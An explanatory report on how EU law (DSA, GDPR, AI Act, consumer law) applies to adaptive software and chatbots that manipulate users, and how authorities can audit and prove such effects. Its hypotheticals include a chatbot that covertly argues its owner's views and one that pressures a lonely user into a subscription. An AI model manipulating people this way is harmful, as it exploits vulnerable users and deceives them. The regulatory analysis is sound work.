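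The systemic-risk duties apply only to designated services. Suppose one in ten of ChatGPT's 159.1 million users discussed a referendum with it, and one in 100 of those changed sides because of its replies. That would be about 159,000 people, an effect that OpenAI would have to take seriously in an assessment of risks to elections.

Consumer law covers the two sales. The Directive's blacklist includes showing paid placements in search results without clearly disclosing them, so a chatbot that recommended the shop's product without mentioning the commission could breach it. Selling the subscription could involve undue influence if the chatbot told a lonely user that their conversation would have to end for the night unless they upgraded.

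The company is also in a weaker position than the headphones marketplace, which had no record that anyone was short of money. The assistant stores the user's misfortunes in plain words. Even if no employee has read them, the company can hardly claim to be unaware of facts that its own software stores and uses to sell things.

The AI Act could cover all three kinds of steering, but only if they caused significant harm or were reasonably likely to. Such harm would be very hard to show for the opinion on rent control. A small private chatbot that covertly argued for its owner's views might therefore break none of these rules, provided it used no political data and had a legal ground for any other personal data it used.

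### Problems in judging adaptive systems

#### Nobody designed the harmful version

If companies were liable only for what they knew their software was doing, they would have a reason not to check. But making them liable for every harmful pattern their software learns would be hard on a company that tested carefully and missed one.

The two views are easier to reconcile if we distinguish orders from fines. An authority can order a company to stop a harmful practice without finding anyone at fault, but a fine under the DSA requires intention or negligence. A company is negligent if reasonable checks would have revealed the pattern.

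A voluntary survey would often be enough to find out whether vulnerable users are worse affected, even if companies object that they would need more sensitive data. The marketplace could ask 2,000 users whether they would struggle to pay an unexpected bill of €100, compare the messages received by those who would and those who would not, and then delete the answers.

#### Each user sees something different

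Because the same software chooses all the messages, an authority can examine how the choice depends on what the company knows about people. It could then order the company to stop using payment data to choose messages, without having to list every message the company may not send. If the authority examined the messages only one at a time, it might find nothing wrong with any of them, and the company could argue that there is no single practice to prohibit.

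This works less well for a language model, because nobody can extract a rule from it. An authority could instead sample conversations at random and count how often the chatbot manipulates people. The rate will not be zero, and if one reply in 10,000 were manipulative, a service that wrote 100 million replies a day would send 10,000 manipulative ones. It would matter whether those went mostly to vulnerable users and whether the company tried to reduce them.

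#### The system changes after an audit

Software that an auditor approves on Monday may behave differently by Friday. Auditors cannot repeat the audit after every change when the software changes with every purchase. Freezing the software between audits would make the results reliable, but it would also prevent the company from making harmless improvements and correcting mistakes.

A better solution is to audit the parts that stay the same and monitor the rest continuously. The fixed parts are mainly the goal, the available messages, the data the software may use and the limits on its choices. For example, the marketplace could set an alarm for when any group of users receives urgency messages more than twice as often as the average. A change to the goal or the data would require a new assessment.

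If the system uses a language model, the company should also keep each version it has used. Otherwise nobody could rerun a conversation from March after a new model replaced the old one in June.

#### The influence lies in the words

A provider could argue that Article 25 regulates interfaces, whereas its chatbot's sentences are speech. Freedom of expression protects persuasion, including persuasion many people dislike. An authority that judged the tone of every reply would have a great deal of power over what chatbots may say.

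But a chatbot's interface is mostly the conversation. If a button labelled "Stay a little longer" can be manipulative, the same words in a reply presumably can be too. The Commission's decision on X, which covered the company's own statements, supports this.

An authority can limit the danger to free expression by judging the technique rather than the opinion. It could allow a chatbot to argue for rent control, but object if the chatbot hid that it had been instructed to do so or used someone's divorce to make them more receptive.

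### What an authority has to prove

The rules require different kinds of proof. To show that the marketplace lacks a legal ground, an authority needs to prove only that the software uses payment data to choose messages. Consumer law and the AI Act also require evidence about the likely effects on people. Under Article 34, an authority may need to show only that the company's risk assessment left out an obvious question.

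#### Access requests

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask a company for a copy of their personal data. The company normally has one month to reply, or three if the request is complex. A shopper could obtain the messages the app sent her, their dates, and any scores or labels attached to her account.

One person's file doesn't show how the company treats others, but people can pool their files. If 300 shoppers did so, a consumer group could compare the messages sent to those who pay in instalments with those sent to the others. Volunteers aren't a representative sample, so a difference would be a good reason to investigate but wouldn't show how many people are affected.

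A bandit may store no label, and the company may have deleted the estimates it used. The GDPR partly makes up for this by requiring companies to be able to demonstrate that their processing is lawful. If a company can't say which data its software used, that counts against it.

#### Test accounts

Researchers and regulators can create accounts that behave identically except in one respect. For the marketplace, they would have half the accounts, chosen at random, sort by price and the other half by popularity. Both groups would use the same kinds of phone at the same times of day. Any difference in the messages the two groups received would then be due to the sorting or to chance.

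To rule out chance, they need enough accounts. A common rule of thumb for the number in each group is:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the approximate share of accounts that receive the message, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The number 16 gives the test about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference.

Suppose about 20% of accounts normally receive an urgency message, and the researchers want to detect a difference of five percentage points. Then n is about 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² = 1,024 accounts per group, or 2,048 in total. For a difference of ten points, 256 per group would be enough, because doubling the difference divides n by four.

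In the headphones example, far fewer accounts would be enough. The software sends the urgency message to about 93% of users who sort by price and pay in instalments, and to about 3% of the others, who receive it only when the software picks at random. Ten accounts of each kind would almost certainly reveal the pattern.

Test accounts can't show whether the message makes people buy, since nobody behind them wants headphones. For that, an authority needs data about real customers, and the number depends heavily on whether it knows which group to look at:

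| Comparison of purchases after the plain offer and "only 2 left" | Difference | Users needed per message |
|---|---|---|
| Users who sort by price and pay in instalments | 4% and 9% | About 390 |
| All users | 5.6% and 5.8% | About 215,000 |

A study that ignored the group would therefore need about 550 times as many people.

Test accounts have other weaknesses. The company may detect and block them, especially if they all connect from one place. They have no real history, so they may miss patterns that appear only after months. An adaptive system also learns from the test accounts, so a large test could change the behaviour it is meant to measure. And 1,000 messages sent to one account aren't equivalent to one message sent to each of 1,000 accounts, because one unusual account could distort the result.

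Researchers can test a chatbot by giving it different memories of its users. They might mention a recent divorce from one group of accounts and a recent holiday from another, then ask the same question about subscriptions from both. People who don't know which group each reply came from can then judge whether the replies put pressure on the user.

#### Experiment logs

The best evidence of a system's effects is often in the company's own records. Companies routinely run A/B tests, which show two versions of a feature to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. TikTok's reported control group is one example.

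A bandit's ordinary log can contain a randomised experiment. The headphones software picks a message at random for one user in ten, so within that tenth, chance alone determines who sees "only 2 left". Each of the three messages goes to a third of the random tenth, and one user in five belongs to the affected group. To find 390 people in the group for each message, an authority would therefore need the records of about 58,500 users. A marketplace with two million users should have many times that number.

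The log has to record which choices were random, what the software knew about the user at the time and what the user did next. Companies may delete this information to save money or to comply with data minimisation. They could usually remove names instead and keep the rest in a less identifiable form.

#### Independent audits

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. If the opinion is negative or has comments, the company has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

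Auditors can see internal documents and test the software, which outsiders can't. The company also pays them, though the DSA prohibits fees that depend on the result and limits how long the same auditor may serve. An audit is most useful if the auditors run their own tests instead of checking that the company has a procedure for running them. In the sleep-reminder experiment, the platform's measure looked sensible, and only a comparison between groups showed that people used the app more.

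#### Researchers' access to data

Article 40(4) of the DSA lets vetted researchers use internal data from very large services to study systemic risks in the EU and how well companies deal with them. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data. They apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, which sends approved requests to the company. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

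In July 2025 the Commission adopted a delegated act that sets out the procedure, and it took effect that October. Its preamble gives data about recommendations and the results of A/B tests as examples of what researchers might request. Such data could give them evidence about effects that they can't get from test accounts.

The system has started slowly. PPC Land reports that six of the eight applications Germany's coordinator had received by the end of 2025 were later withdrawn. But researchers have begun to use it to study AI. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the research group AlgorithmWatch is using its access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers will be able to make similar requests about ChatGPT.

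Article 40(12) also gives researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, access to data already public on a very large service. This is useful for studying posts on a social network, but much less so for a chatbot whose conversations are private. Researchers who want to know how ChatGPT talks to vulnerable people will need vetted access, test accounts or volunteers who donate their conversations. Donated conversations can contain private medical and family details, including about people who never agreed to take part.

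#### What authorities can demand

The Commission can require a very large service to answer questions, explain its algorithms and give access to its databases. It can also inspect the company's offices, interview people who consent, appoint outside experts and order the company to keep documents. A company that supplies incorrect or misleading information can be fined up to 1% of its annual turnover. The Commission says that for ChatGPT these powers extend to "any related system". That should make it harder for OpenAI to withhold information about its memory or advertising systems.

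Data protection authorities have similar powers over companies of any size, including access to personal data and premises. In consumer cases, a court or authority can require the trader to prove a factual claim. The marketplace would then have to show that only two pairs of headphones were left.

The DSA text from the Council of the European Union limits orders for information about particular users to what the provider has already collected to run its service. Such an order can't make the marketplace reconstruct why its software chose a message last March. An authority that suspects an adaptive system of manipulating people should therefore secure the logs and model versions before it tells the company exactly what it is looking for.
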